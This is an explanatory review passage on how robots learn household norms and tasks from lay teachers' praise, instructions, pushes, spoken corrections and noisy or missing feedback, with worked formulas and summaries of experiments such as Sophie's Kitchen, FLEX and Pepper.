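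The dog experiments support this picture of teachers only in part. Ho and colleagues found that participants' ratings of the dog's ability closely followed its true ability, with an average correlation of 0.95, so people who train one learner over several days seem to know its usual standard. Their praise also fell as the dog improved. But after seven perfect days they were still giving about +0.4 for correct steps, when the advantage would have been zero. Extra praise for a step the dog already gets right does little harm. But if a teacher praises everything acceptable, COACH strengthens whatever the dog happens to do, including steps away from the house. A bystander who has never seen the robot doesn't know its usual behaviour, and so can't judge an action against it.

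### What followed

Deep TAMER (2018) and Deep COACH (2019) added neural networks so that machines could learn from images. Trainers taught Deep TAMER an Atari bowling game with only about 15 minutes of feedback. These versions can handle far more complicated situations, but they interpret praise the same way as the original TAMER and COACH.

Other researchers tried to infer what the teacher wants overall. The message readers in the 2019 experiments did this with Bayes' rule:

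*P*(policy | feedback) ∝ *P*(policy) × *P*(*f*₁ | *s*₁, *a*₁, policy) × *P*(*f*₂ | *s*₂, *a*₂, policy) × …

A candidate policy becomes more probable each time the teacher gives the feedback expected from someone teaching it. One of the two message readers covered all 2,592 ways of choosing one move for each tile outside the house. The other covered only the 398 policies that would be best if each tile were worth −1, 0 or +1. The second approach resembles the toddler's inference about the knife, because it tries to work out the purpose behind the feedback. But people trained the first message reader faster in the initial dog experiment. Praise for steps along the path made the second assign more probability to the path itself being valuable, and people had to teach it that only the house was valuable.

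Preference labels offer another way to avoid the loop. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues had people compare pairs of short video clips of a machine's behaviour, trained a reward function to predict their choices, and trained the machine to maximise the predicted reward. People should prefer a clip of a dog going into the house to one of a dog walking in circles, as long as the clips are long enough to show the difference.

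## How people without training teach robots

Any algorithm that learns from praise and scolding depends on an assumption about how people praise and scold. Early designers assumed that people would give rewards in the way the algorithm required. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal tested this by having 18 people train Sophie, a simulated robot, to bake a cake. Most later experiments have also had people teach tasks, such as sorting shapes or moving an arm to a target, and only a few have had them teach norms.

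### More praise than blame

Sophie's kitchen had a shelf, a table and an oven, and the robot had to combine flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, pour the batter into a tray and put the tray in the oven. Participants could teach the robot only by using the mouse to send it a reward between −1 and +1, whenever they liked. They could also click on an object to show that the reward was about that object, although the algorithm ignored this. All but one participant succeeded in teaching the task.

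On average, 69.8% of a participant's rewards were positive. Most participants gave more praise than blame even in the first quarter of training, when the robot was making most of its mistakes, so the robot's progress doesn't explain the imbalance. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people wanted to encourage the robot, or that they gave up on negative rewards because it showed no immediate reaction to them. A later version supports the first explanation, because teachers who had a separate button for encouragement used the rewards less to encourage the robot.

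People also used rewards to steer the robot's next action. Fifteen of the 18 people rewarded the bowl or the tray while it stood empty on the shelf. It had contributed nothing yet, so they presumably meant "use this next". But the algorithm credited the reward to the robot's last action. For example, the robot might have just put the eggs back on the shelf when the teacher sent +1 to point it towards the bowl. At the experiment's learning rate, and assuming all values started at zero, the estimated value of putting the eggs back would rise by 0.3.

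In a second paper, *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) changed the robot so that it could accept guidance about its next action. A new group of users trained it significantly better on several measures. The project's summary, MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen*, also recommends that a robot show what it is about to do, for instance by looking at an object first, so that a teacher who sees a mistake coming can respond before it happens.

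The number of rewards people gave per action rose over the first three quarters of training, although Thomaz and colleagues had expected feedback to decline as the novelty wore off. In interviews, participants said they had come to realise that their feedback was helping, even though the robot didn't respond at once. However, an algorithm of this kind benefits most from early rewards. The dog trainers in the experiments by Ho and colleagues rewarded less as training went on, perhaps because they had to keep responding to a dog that already walked home perfectly, whereas Sophie's teachers could end the session once they were satisfied.

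Some of Sophie's teachers were not strictly laypeople. On average, the teachers rated their experience with machine learning at 3.7 out of 7, which Thomaz and colleagues describe as above average.

### Teaching norms to a healthcare robot

In an experiment described in *Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching* (2023), Vivienne Chi and Bertram Malle had people teach a simulated robot the norms of appropriate behavior in a healthcare setting. The robot proposed an action, and the teacher chose either to instruct it or to evaluate the proposal. Most teachers (89.5%) used both methods. Their choice depended on how difficult the task was, what the robot had just done and how much progress it had made. In *When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies* (2023), Chi and Malle report that the choice also depended on how much the teacher had come to trust the robot.

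These teachers had only two methods to choose from. The figure shows that people rarely keep to one method when they have both, but not what they would do with more options. The people who answered Hilpert and colleagues in their own words used more kinds of teaching, though for tasks rather than norms. Together, the two studies are decent evidence that a robot built for one kind of signal would frustrate most of its teachers.

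A robot that proposes an action before taking it can also learn a prohibition before anybody has broken it. For example, a hospital robot that asks before waking a patient can learn when not to do so without disturbing anyone's sleep. But a robot can't ask about everything, and it needs some sign that a rule might exist before it will ask.

If teachers change methods in response to a robot's progress, the change gives information about how well they think it is learning. A nurse who stops rating a robot's proposals and starts telling it what to do may have concluded that it doesn't understand. Common learning methods either accept only one type of feedback or treat variation in feedback as noise. *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics* (2024) warns that they may therefore discard valuable information.

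Teaching also affects the teacher. In *Interactive Human-Robot Teaching Recovers and Builds Trust, Even With Imperfect Learners*, Chi and Malle (2024) randomly assigned people to either teach or supervise a virtual healthcare robot. Over 15 trials, the robot went from making frequent mistakes to behaving almost flawlessly. Even when the robot learned slowly, the teachers lost less trust after its early mistakes than the supervisors did, trusted it more on additional tasks, and took more of the credit for its improvement.

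The experimenters controlled the robot's performance, so the teachers' greater trust can't have come from teaching it better. The experiment is therefore good evidence that taking part in teaching raises trust, even when the robot is no more capable. A household robot needs people who will keep correcting it through its error-prone first weeks, and trust should help with that. But people who trust a robot because they taught it may stop checking what it does in new situations, where it is most likely to have misjudged how widely a norm applies.

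### One reward function from two kinds of signal

In *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback* (2022), Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues, including Chi and Malle, designed a learner for teachers who mix instruction and evaluation. The learner moves around a grid of 5 by 10 coloured cells. It has to reach a cell of the goal colour and avoid cells of prohibited colours, which stand for rooms a robot must not enter.

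The learner's reward function is a score for each of the five colours. From these scores it works out the long-run value of each possible move, and it turns the values into a policy, π(*a*|*s*), the probability of making move *a* in cell *s*. Moves with higher values get higher probabilities. After each signal, the learner adjusts the colour scores so that its policy fits the signal better. It does this by reducing a loss, a number that measures how badly the policy fits, and it uses a different loss for each kind of signal:

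Instruction: loss = −log π(*a*\*|*s*)

Evaluation: loss = −*f* × log π(*a*|*s*)

Here *a*\* is the move the teacher named, *a* is the move the learner made, and *f* is the teacher's rating of that move, for example from −2 to +2. A single instruction works like a rating of +1 for a move the learner may never have tried. The learner also stores the instructions it has received and tries to fit them all at once.

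Suppose the learner is equally likely to go up, down, left or right. If the teacher says "left", the instruction loss raises the value of going left by 0.75 and lowers the value of each other move by 0.25. If the learner instead goes up and gets a rating of −2, the evaluation loss lowers the value of going up by 1.5 and raises the value of each other move by 0.5. One of those other moves may lead into another forbidden room, but the learner can't tell this from the rating.

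The learner can change these values only by changing the colour scores, so one correction about a red cell affects its behaviour near every red cell. This makes learning fast, but it works because the designers had already decided that colour mattered. When someone corrects a household robot over a wet cup, no designer has decided in advance which feature of the situation matters.

No human taught this learner. Hsiung and colleagues wrote programs to play the teacher, and compared several styles of teaching:

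- One simulated teacher judged each move by its long-term value, given how the learner was currently behaving. Learners that gave weight to the future then reached the goal but entered many forbidden rooms. Short-sighted learners entered few, but hardly ever reached the goal.
- Another judged only the latest move, assumed perfect behaviour from then on, and added a penalty for entering a forbidden room. Learners that gave weight to the future did well on both counts.
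- A third mixed ratings of this second type with instructions, choosing between them at random. More instruction tended to mean fewer violations, and more evaluation tended to mean that the learner reached the goal more often.

The best compromise was 70% instruction and 30% evaluation. Hsiung and colleagues say the exact proportions made only a modest difference, so this split shouldn't be taken as advice for human teachers.

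They argue that if real teachers resemble the mixed teacher, the learner should do well with them, perhaps better, because people choose their method for a reason rather than at random. That is possible, but people choose partly by watching the learner's progress, and the simulated teacher whose ratings depended on the learner's current behaviour trained it poorly. COACH was designed for ratings much like those. Only an experiment with human teachers could show which effect is stronger.

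In a follow-up, *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* (2022), teachers could say which rooms were acceptable instead of commenting on individual moves, and the robot learned faster and performed better. The prohibitions in both papers are much simpler than household norms because they have no exceptions and only one teacher defines them. Hsiung and colleagues acknowledge that people often disagree about norms, and suggest that a robot might ask them to resolve the disagreement.

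### Examples that leave the rule unclear

A person can also teach a rule by showing cases that fit it and cases that don't. In *Optimality of Human Teachers for Robot Learners*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2010) asked 24 people to teach a humanoid robot called Simon what a "house" was. A house was a pink triangle above a square, with the pieces any size and the square any colour. Participants arranged two paper shapes on a table, then either told Simon whether the shapes made a house or asked it whether they did.

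An ideal teacher needs five examples to teach what counts as a house. The first house leaves 64 (2⁶) possible definitions, because each of its six features may or may not matter. A second house that differs in all three irrelevant features reduces the number to 8. The teacher then shows three arrangements that are not houses, each with one essential feature changed, such as a green triangle in place of the pink one. Each halves the number of possible definitions, from 8 to 4 to 2 to 1.

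Nearly everyone sensibly began with a house, but only two of the 24 people changed all the irrelevant features at once. Only about a third of the non-house examples were as informative as they could have been. The rest either gave Simon no new information or changed so many features that it couldn't tell which one mattered. The six people who did teach the exact definition needed 10.7 examples on average, about twice the minimum.

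In a second experiment, 20 people taught a simulated Simon one concept without advice and then another, "ice cream". For the second concept, half of them were told only to use as few examples and questions as possible, while the others received the ideal strategy in three steps.

| | Real robot, no advice | Simulated robot, no advice | Told to use few examples | Given the strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
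| Taught the exact definition | 6 of 24 | 8 of 20 | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Robot ended up classifying every case correctly | 14 of 24 | 18 of 20 | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Robot's average accuracy score over the first five examples (ideal teacher: 0.82) | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.72 |

The robot goes by the majority of the definitions it has not yet ruled out, so it can classify every case correctly while more than one definition remains. People who were trying to be quick often stopped too soon. Those with the strategy taught much faster at the start, but only one of the ten finished in five examples. Most had trouble with the cases that were not ice cream. They would change one essential feature, such as the colour of the cone, and then change the same feature to another wrong value, and this second change taught the robot nothing.

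The same difficulty probably arises with norms, though Simon was learning a concept. The most useful examples for teaching a robot that nothing wet may go on wood would be near misses, such as a dry cup on the wooden table and a wet cup on the glass one, each with the comment "this is fine". People have little reason to think of these cases, since nothing has gone wrong in them. Cakmak and Thomaz suggest that people supply the positive examples, which they do fairly well, and that the robot ask about the rest.

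In *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration* (2019), lay teachers who demonstrated movements to a robot without guidance tended to underestimate how many demonstrations it needed. Feedback on their teaching improved the robot's performance and made the results more consistent across teachers. Teachers also seemed to catch slips, such as demonstrating the wrong target, when the robot replayed what they had just shown it.

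People teaching a robot don't necessarily begin with a demonstration. In *Uncovering Patterns in Humans that Teach Robots through Demonstrations and Feedback* (2024), 58 people taught a simulated arm three reaching tasks with a limited budget of demonstrations and ratings, and they tended to use ratings earlier than demonstrations. This is surprising because a demonstration should help a robot most before it has learned anything. The participants may have been saving demonstrations for problems that ratings couldn't fix, but the results are preliminary and don't establish a reason.

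### What teachers think the robot has learned

A teacher who doesn't know how a robot learns can't easily choose good examples for it. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (2019), a robot gave its teachers signs of what it had learned so far. These signs helped people teach the robot better when it had started with a mistaken expectation. In another condition, the robot could not perceive a feature on which the task depended, so teaching could not improve its performance, but the signs gave teachers a more accurate idea of what it could learn. Similarly, a robot that can't detect water couldn't learn the rule about wet cups, and without such signs a family might go on correcting it for weeks.

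Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025), in *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, tried to measure the gap between what teachers intend and what a robot learns. They had 150 people teach a virtual robot the concepts it needed for a sudoku-like puzzle. In each of up to 25 turns, a participant laid out three tokens, which could differ in shape, colour and size, and typed what the robot was supposed to learn from them. The robot learned only from the tokens, so if all three were small, for example, it learned "small", whatever the participant had typed.

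A language model compared the typed intention with what the robot had learned, and the system calculated a mismatch score:

mismatch = 1 − (concepts learned that the teacher intended) ÷ (all concepts learned)

A turn in which the robot learned nothing scored 1. The paper's example does not fit the formula. In it, a teacher wants to show different shapes and colours but lays out two circles and a square in three colours, so the robot learns only about colours. The paper scores this as 0.5, but the formula gives 0 because the teacher intended everything the robot learned. Getting 0.5 would require dividing by the number of concepts the teacher intended.

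One group of 50 received feedback based on this score. Another was told only whether the robot had learned anything in the last turn, and a third received neither kind of feedback.

| | Feedback on intention | Feedback on success only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score, as a share of the maximum | 80.9% | 73.4% | 68.3% |
| "I have a correct mental model about how the RiddleBot learns" (1 to 5) | 2.06 | 2.24 | 2.28 |
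| "I was frustrated" (1 to 5) | 4.56 | 4.28 | 4.48 |

Feedback on intention clearly helped compared with no feedback on either intention or success. Its advantage over simple feedback on success was barely significant, and only because Richter and colleagues used a one-sided test. They conclude that feedback on intention also improved people's understanding of the robot, because participants who received it taught more concepts over time. But those participants did not think they understood the robot any better, and all three groups were very frustrated. The feedback may have kept people from repeating mistakes without showing them why they were mistakes.

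Teaching a robot a puzzle in a single session is also very different from living with one. *How Do Human Users Teach a Continual Learning Robot* (2023) concludes that the tightly controlled tests researchers normally use for robots that keep learning are inadequate, because real users teach them in many different ways. People can also lose trust in such a robot from one session to the next if it forgets what they taught it.

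*Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan for a more realistic test, which has no results yet. The teachers will be carers of older adults, including nurses, therapists, relatives and neighbours, with no background in robotics or computer science. They will teach a pair of robot arms by moving the arms through household tasks, in a research house at Georgia Tech rather than in their own homes.

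On the first of three visits, participants will practise dividing a task into smaller skills and then watch videos of an expert doing it. On the second, a language model will comment on their plans, and they can watch the robot try what it has learned, either physically or in augmented reality. On the third, they will choose their own tasks. The set tasks, such as stacking plastic containers, involve only handling objects, but a carer might introduce norms on the third visit, for example by insisting that the robot never reach across someone who is eating.

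The researchers will record how well the robot performs and how closely this matches what each teacher expected, which may show whether people understand a robot better with practice. A second group will skip the first visit, to show whether the training helps. But people who attend that visit will also have spent more time with the robot. Although the researchers plan to adjust for this statistically, it may be hard to tell the effect of the videos from that of an extra day's practice.

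## How a robot turns one correction into a general rule

Untrained teachers rarely show a robot where a rule stops applying, so the robot needs another way to determine the rule's scope. Many systems use a list of features, which are measurable properties of a situation, such as how high the robot is holding a cup above the table. A correction changes how much weight the robot gives a feature, and the new weight applies in every situation where that feature is present.

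### A push on the arm

The most common way to control a robot arm that people may touch is to treat a push as a disturbance. The arm gives way like a spring and returns to its planned path when the person lets go, so the person has to push again. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) instead treats the push as evidence that the robot has the wrong goal, and uses it to change how the robot does the rest of the task.

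Their robot scores a path by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results. When somebody pushes the arm, the robot guesses the whole path that the person would have liked:

new path = old path + μ*A*⁻¹*U*

*U* is the force at the moment of the push and zero at every other moment, and μ sets how far a given force moves the path. *A*⁻¹ spreads the change to neighbouring points, while the start and the end stay where they were. The robot then compares the features of the two paths and shifts its weights by the difference:

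new weights = old weights + α × (features of new path − features of old path)

The learning rate α sets how much one push changes the weights. The formula follows from assuming that the person prefers the new path to the old one, and that the right weights are probably close to the current ones. The robot then plans the best path under the new weights and continues along it.

Suppose a robot is carrying a dripping cup to the draining board. It favours short paths, with a fixed weight of −1 per metre. It also measures how many metres of a path lie over bare wood and how many lie within arm's reach of a person, but both of these start with a weight of 0. The planned path is 2 metres long and crosses 0.8 metres of wooden table. A resident pushes the arm towards the edge of the table, which reduces the distance over wood to 0.3 metres, a change of −0.5. But the resident is standing on that side,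 so the distance within arm's reach of a person grows by 0.2 metres. If α is 1, the weight for wood becomes −0.5 and the weight for being near people becomes +0.2. The robot has learned to avoid wood, but also to favour paths near people, which nobody meant to teach it.

To limit such accidents, Losey and colleagues tried a version that changes only the weight of the feature that the push altered most. In the example that is wood, and the scores change as follows:

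| Path | Length | Over bare wood | Score before the push | Score after the push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across the table | 2.0 m | 0.8 m | −2.0 | −2.4 |
| The path the robot guessed from the push | 2.2 m | 0.3 m | −2.2 | −2.35 |
| All the way round the table | 2.3 m | 0 m | −2.3 | −2.3 |

The robot now goes all the way round, further than the resident pushed it. It would also avoid a wooden shelf later in the same trip, because the weight applies to wood in general, not just to one table. However, the weight only discourages crossing wood and doesn't forbid it. If the way round were 2.5 metres long, the robot would still carry the cup over 0.3 metres of wood, and the resident would have to push it again.

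How broadly the robot applies a correction depends on how the designer defined the feature. After the same push, a robot with a feature for "bare wood" would avoid carrying both wet and dry cups over the table, while one with a feature for "wet things over bare wood" would avoid carrying only the wet ones.

How far a push should spread along the path is also a guess. In *Learning from Extrapolated Corrections* (2018), Zhang and Dragan compared two versions of *A*. One moves only the point the person touched, so the arm lurches out and back. The other makes the change taper off smoothly towards both ends. They had 26 Berkeley students teach a robot arm to carry a cup, and the smooth version led to better paths, clearly in one of two settings and marginally in the other. The students also said it came closer to what they had in mind. But in simulated rooms crowded with many kinds of object,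 a wide spread often did worse, because it also changed the path's distance from objects unrelated to the correction, and the robot learned about those too.

Robots that learn from pushes seem to save people effort. In the first of two studies by Losey and colleagues, ten people corrected a robot arm that tilted a cup, carried it too high or moved it over a laptop. They used less force and spent less time correcting a robot that learned than one that sprang back. They also rated the learning robot higher for understanding what they wanted (5.1 against 1.7 on a seven-point scale), but found it no more predictable.

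A second study, with 12 people, compared changing every weight with changing one at a time. When the cup was both tilted and too high, changing one weight at a time brought the robot closer to the right goal. When only the height was wrong, this method prevented accidental changes to the cup's angle, but the robot learned the height less accurately. Changing one weight at a time is therefore a reasonable guard against clumsy pushes, despite this loss of accuracy. All but one of the 22 participants in the two studies had a technical background, so they were not typical lay teachers.

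Both versions learn from each push separately. In *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021), the robot instead considers how several pushes are connected, which could help when someone makes a second push only to fix the side effects of the first.

### When the feature that matters is missing

A robot with no feature for wood can't learn to avoid it. Worse, the update above will still change something, because almost any push alters some feature the robot does have.

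Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, gave the robot a way to notice this. It works out the weakest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount, and compares that with the push it felt. People don't usually waste effort, so if the real push was much stronger than necessary, the person was probably trying to change something else. The robot's confidence that it understands the push is:

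β = *k* ÷ (2λ × (strength of the real push² − strength of the weakest push²))

Here *k* is the number of dimensions in which the person can push, and λ is how much people are assumed to dislike effort. Suppose the robot's model of what people want includes only height, and a person twists its wrist to level a tilted cup, which also lowers the arm a little. If the twist has a strength of 5 and a push of 3 straight down would have lowered the arm just as much, the difference between the squares is 16. If *k*/2λ is 1, β is about 0.06. Someone who wanted the cup lower might push with a strength of 5 when 4.9 would have been enough, and β would then be about 1.

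The robot converts β into a probability that one of its features explains the push, using earlier pushes whose purpose the researchers knew. It also takes into account how well the change in features fits its current weights. It then multiplies the shift in its weights by this probability, so a probability of 20% reduces a shift of 0.5 to 0.1.

In a study with 12 people, this test reduced unintended learning when the relevant feature was missing and did no measurable harm when it was present. But when the feature was missing, the robot still didn't learn what people wanted. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot with low confidence could either ignore the push or stop and ask. For norms, asking seems much better, because a resident who has just objected to something will be unhappy if the robot keeps doing it.

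The test can also mislead the robot. A robot might have a feature for nearness to people but none for wood. If the resident pulls the cup off the table straight towards themselves, the pull is an efficient way to bring the cup closer to a person, so the robot would be confident in the wrong explanation. Bobu and colleagues found the same problem with demonstrations. They asked 12 people to move a cup while keeping it away from their own bodies, but the robot had no feature for distance from a person's body. Some routes also happened to avoid a laptop, and from one of these the robot confidently concluded that the goal was to avoid the laptop. Its confidence fell when it considered all 12 demonstrations, because other people had not avoided the laptop. A household robot may not get such varied evidence if everyone corrects it at the same table.

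In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the robot names the feature it is unsure about and asks for demonstrations that would clarify it. This should help when the robot can detect wood but hasn't learned whether wood matters. If the robot has no representation of wood, someone needs to tell it about that feature.

### From "not there" to a stored rule

Speech can supply a missing feature, and language models have made it much easier for robots to use speech this way. *QuickLAP* (2025) combines physical and spoken correction. The teacher pushes the robot to show precisely what should change and explains aloud why.

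*Distilling and Retrieving Generalizable Knowledge for Robot Manipulation via Language Corrections* (2023), by Zha, Cui and colleagues, describes an early system that learned from speech alone. A language model extracts reusable knowledge from a series of spoken corrections and stores it. When the robot faces a new task or object, it retrieves whatever it learned in situations that look similar or have similar descriptions. In the first round, the system needed half as many corrections as systems in which a language model wrote the robot's code directly, and after two rounds it needed few or none. The scope of a correction depends on how the system measures similarity. The robot might retrieve a rule about a wooden table when it faces a wooden shelf, but it might equally retrieve it for a glass table of the same shape.

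A more recent system, FLEX, edits the robot's list of features. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) gives the example of a robot carrying coffee whose owner says, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model makes three kinds of edit in turn:

- It checks whether any existing feature covers the complaint. If none does, it names a new one, such as distance from the laptop, and writes the code to measure it.
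- It guesses the purpose behind the complaint and widens features to fit, so that distance from the laptop becomes distance from any electronic device.
- It removes features that seem irrelevant, such as distance from a wooden bowl.

The robot then learns from demonstrations, not from words alone, how much weight to give each of these features. FLEX doesn't use the extra information in a remark such as "stay even further away from the laptop".

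"Not there" would be harder to generalize, because it mentions neither the cup nor the table. FLEX also gives the language model a written description of the task and the surroundings. If that description included a dripping cup and a wooden table, the model might infer that the speaker wanted to protect wood from water, and extend the rule to all bare wood. If the description left out the water, the model would have to infer another purpose.

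The widening step matters a great deal. In seven simple navigation tests, in which a score of 1 meant the best possible path, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1. Its lowest score was in the test that required only widening, where a rival that could only add features scored 0.59. A language model that rewrote the whole list scored anywhere from 0.64 to 0.99. In longer simulated tests, a robot arm carried coffee, a lit candle or a bowling ball through five stages with different objects on the table. FLEX learned the intended goal after one or two corrections and kept performing well as corrections accumulated, while its rivals got worse. The robot also continued to do well on earlier stages in these tests, even though removing features looks risky for norms, since a house rule can still hold when it has nothing to do with the latest complaint.

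FLEX, like a child, needs prior assumptions to choose between a narrow rule and a wide one. It takes them from a language model trained on what many people have written about coffee and laptops. This probably works well for water on wood. It would work badly in a home where the residents protect only one table, because it belonged to somebody's grandmother. According to the paper, FLEX handles widely held preferences easily but breaks down for personal or counterintuitive ones.

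### Explicit permissions and prohibitions

Weights on features don't clearly show what a robot may or may not do. Other researchers have had robots store norms as explicit statements, which a person can inspect and correct.

In *What am I allowed to do here?*, Ayub and Wagner (2020) taught permissions to Pepper, a humanoid robot, by letting it ask questions. They drove it to ten rooms on a university campus, two each of bathrooms, classrooms, libraries, offices and kitchens. In each room, Pepper turned its head to film the surroundings, then guessed the type of room or reported that the type was new. It was right in eight of the ten rooms. After the experimenter gave the right answer, Pepper asked up to three randomly chosen yes-or-no questions about whether it was allowed to do things such as talk loudly, watch or walk around.

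Pepper stored each answer under the type of room, so what it learned in one library applied to every library. The results suggest this scope was too wide. According to the permissions it recorded, there were six cases in which Pepper asked the same question in both rooms of a type, and the two answers differed in all six. But the experimenter based the answers on earlier studies of norms, so they may differ because people in those studies disagreed, not because the rooms called for different rules.

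Pepper recorded conflicting answers as an interval. The lower end is the strength of the evidence for a permission, and the upper end is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it. In the first library, the experimenter said that Pepper was not allowed to talk quietly, which gave an interval from 0 to 0. In the second, the answer was yes, and the interval widened to 0 to 0.5. This still favoured "no", even though there had been one answer each way, so the order in which a robot visited two rooms could affect what it learned. Pepper did not yet use these norms to choose its actions.

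Ownership norms depend more on who owns an object than on which room it is in. Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2019), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, built a system that searches for the conditions of a rule. When someone forbids an action on an object, the search starts from a rule that forbids the action on everything. It then adds conditions, such as "if it is red" or "if somebody owns it", to exclude objects on which the robot knows the action is allowed. If a resident stops the robot from throwing away a photograph, and the robot has no example of anything it may throw away, the search keeps the rule against throwing anything away. Unlike the children's size principle, this method doesn't treat a run of similar violations as a reason to prefer a narrow rule. It needs examples of what is allowed, which lay teachers seldom mention. In one test, the system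 instead counted the lack of a correction as permission, which is safe only if teachers object to every mistake.

The system handles rules stated in words differently. If someone says "Don't touch my stuff!", it may narrow the rule to "while I'm using it", but it will not widen the rule to everybody's belongings. Tan and colleagues reason that speakers often leave out details that the context supplies, but rarely state a narrow rule when they mean a broad one. That seems right for "my stuff", but a resident who says "no cups on this table" may well mean other tables too.

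A correction can also mean that the robot knows the rule but has misjudged who owns something. If it knows not to throw away owned objects, and somebody stops it from throwing away a block it thought was unowned, it can either infer that the block has an owner or look for a new rule. The robot looks for a new rule only when more than 10% of the permissions it has received conflict with its existing rules.

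Tan and colleagues tested the rule search on 20 simulated coloured blocks with three hidden rules, such as one against throwing away anything that somebody owned. When the robot knew who owned what and learned what was allowed for every block, its rules were right 99.5% of the time. With this information for only a quarter of the blocks, they were right 78.7% of the time, compared with 58.3% for a robot that assumed everything was allowed. But the rules it learned from little information often differed considerably from the real ones, so they could be right for these blocks and still be wrong elsewhere.

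The search can only use conditions the designers have supplied terms for, so a system with terms for colour, place and owner could not learn a rule about wet cups. Olson and Forbus (2021), in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, used a large database of everyday actions and places to help a program learn norms from plain English sentences. The program records the behaviour, the context, how permissible the behaviour is and how common it is, and it can leave the context blank if the speaker doesn't mention one. It treats "You should not eat on the bus" as a statement about what is permissible, and "People never eat on the bus" as a statement only about what is common. Leaving the context blank avoids recording a guess, but a robot still has to decide what to do in the next room. The program also couldn't store anything from "not there" on its own, because every entry needs a behaviour.

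### Testing the scope with people

In the studies of pushes and of FLEX, researchers chose the goal themselves and showed participants the path the robot should take, because they couldn't otherwise have measured how close the robot came to what each person wanted. These studies therefore show how well people can convey somebody else's goal, but not how broadly a person who objects to a cup on a table means the objection to apply. In the tests of Pepper and of the ownership system, the teachers were the researchers or a computer program.

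The FLEX study comes closest to testing scope, because the objects changed between stages, so the robot had to apply what it had learned to new ones. Its 12 participants typed their own corrections and rated FLEX better at understanding their intent than either of two simpler methods. But the researchers had decided the scope of the rules in advance. The coffee rule, for example, covered all electronics, so a robot that protected only the laptop would have scored badly, even if that was all a participant would have wanted at home.

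*A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) describes an experiment on whether corrections carry over between tasks. Participants help a robot stand a cup upright on a table, with remarks such as "grasp the cup from the top". The robot then has to stand a box upright on a shelf, with or without the skills it has stored, which can show whether people have to correct it less the second time. If the robot applies a skill too widely, people can see the mistake when the box falls over, but they may not notice if it applies a prohibition too widely.

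Researchers could fairly easily test directly whether a robot has learned how widely a rule applies. After one correction, they could ask the teacher whether a dry cup on the same table, a wet vase on a wooden shelf or a wet cup on glass would also be wrong, and compare the answers with what the robot would do. They would have to ask the other residents too, to test whether the robot had learned a norm or just one person's wish.

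## Mistaken, missing and biased feedback

A robot that turns one push or remark into a general rule will generalise its teacher's mistakes too. A resident may press the wrong button, a parent may be too tired to object, and a visitor may mistake laminate for oak. These kinds of teacher noise affect a learner differently. Random mistakes cancel out as feedback accumulates. Silence does little harm if the learner accounts for how often people let violations pass. Biased feedback errs in the same direction each time, so more of it reinforces the wrong rule.

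### Random mistakes

Policy shaping, the method that treats praise and scolding as labels, has a formula for random mistakes. Suppose a teacher's labels are right with probability *C*, and an action has received *D* more approvals than disapprovals. If the action was equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand, the probability that it is right is now:

*C*ᴰ ÷ (*C*ᴰ + (1 − *C*)ᴰ)

If the teacher is right 80% of the time (*C* = 0.8) and approvals outnumber disapprovals by three (*D* = 3), the probability is 0.512 ÷ 0.520, or about 98%. Each approval multiplies the odds by *C*/(1 − *C*), here 4, and each disapproval divides them by 4, so ten approvals and seven disapprovals have the same effect as three approvals alone. If the teacher is right only 55% of the time, each approval multiplies the odds by just 1.22, and the learner needs 21 net approvals to reach the same probability.

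*Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues) tested the formula on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, with a program as the teacher. When the program commented on every move but was right only 55% of the time, a learner using the formula did about as well in Pac-Man as one with no teacher. Three rival methods, which converted the same comments into rewards, did worse than the learner with no teacher. The comparison somewhat favors policy shaping, because the researchers gave it the true value of *C* but tuned the rivals for a perfect teacher.

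In practice a learner has to guess *C*, the teacher's accuracy. When the true value was 0.8 and the learner assumed 0.55, it barely used the teacher's feedback. Learning was faster in these two games when the learner assumed a perfect teacher, but Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating *C* can lead to a poor policy, especially when feedback is rare. For example, if a robot assumes 95% accuracy when the truth is 60%, three approvals of an action will make it 99.99% sure that the action is right, when it should be 77% sure.

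The formula also assumes that each label is an independent judgement. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, point out that a person who misjudges an action once may well misjudge it again. If a resident who thinks the laminate table is oak scolds the robot ten times for putting a wet cup on it, a robot that assumes a *C* of 0.8 will put the odds that the cup is forbidden there at over a million to one, even though the ten scoldings are little more evidence than the first alone.

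### Silence

Suppose a resident objects to 40% of violations and, by mistake, to 5% of acceptable acts. Silence then follows 60% of violations and 95% of acceptable acts, so one silence multiplies the odds of a violation by 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63. Five silences lower the odds about tenfold (0.63⁵). A robot that started at even odds should then assign a 9% probability to the act breaking a rule. One objection would raise the odds eightfold (0.40/0.05) and nearly cancel all five silences.

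A second robot that counted each silence as approval from a teacher with a *C* of 0.8 would divide the odds by 4 each time. After two silences it would put the chance of a violation at 6%, lower than the first robot's estimate after five. But the teacher has a 36% chance of staying silent about a forbidden act twice in a row, and only an 8% chance of doing so five times in a row. The second robot would therefore become confident sooner, and more often wrongly, that a forbidden act was allowed.

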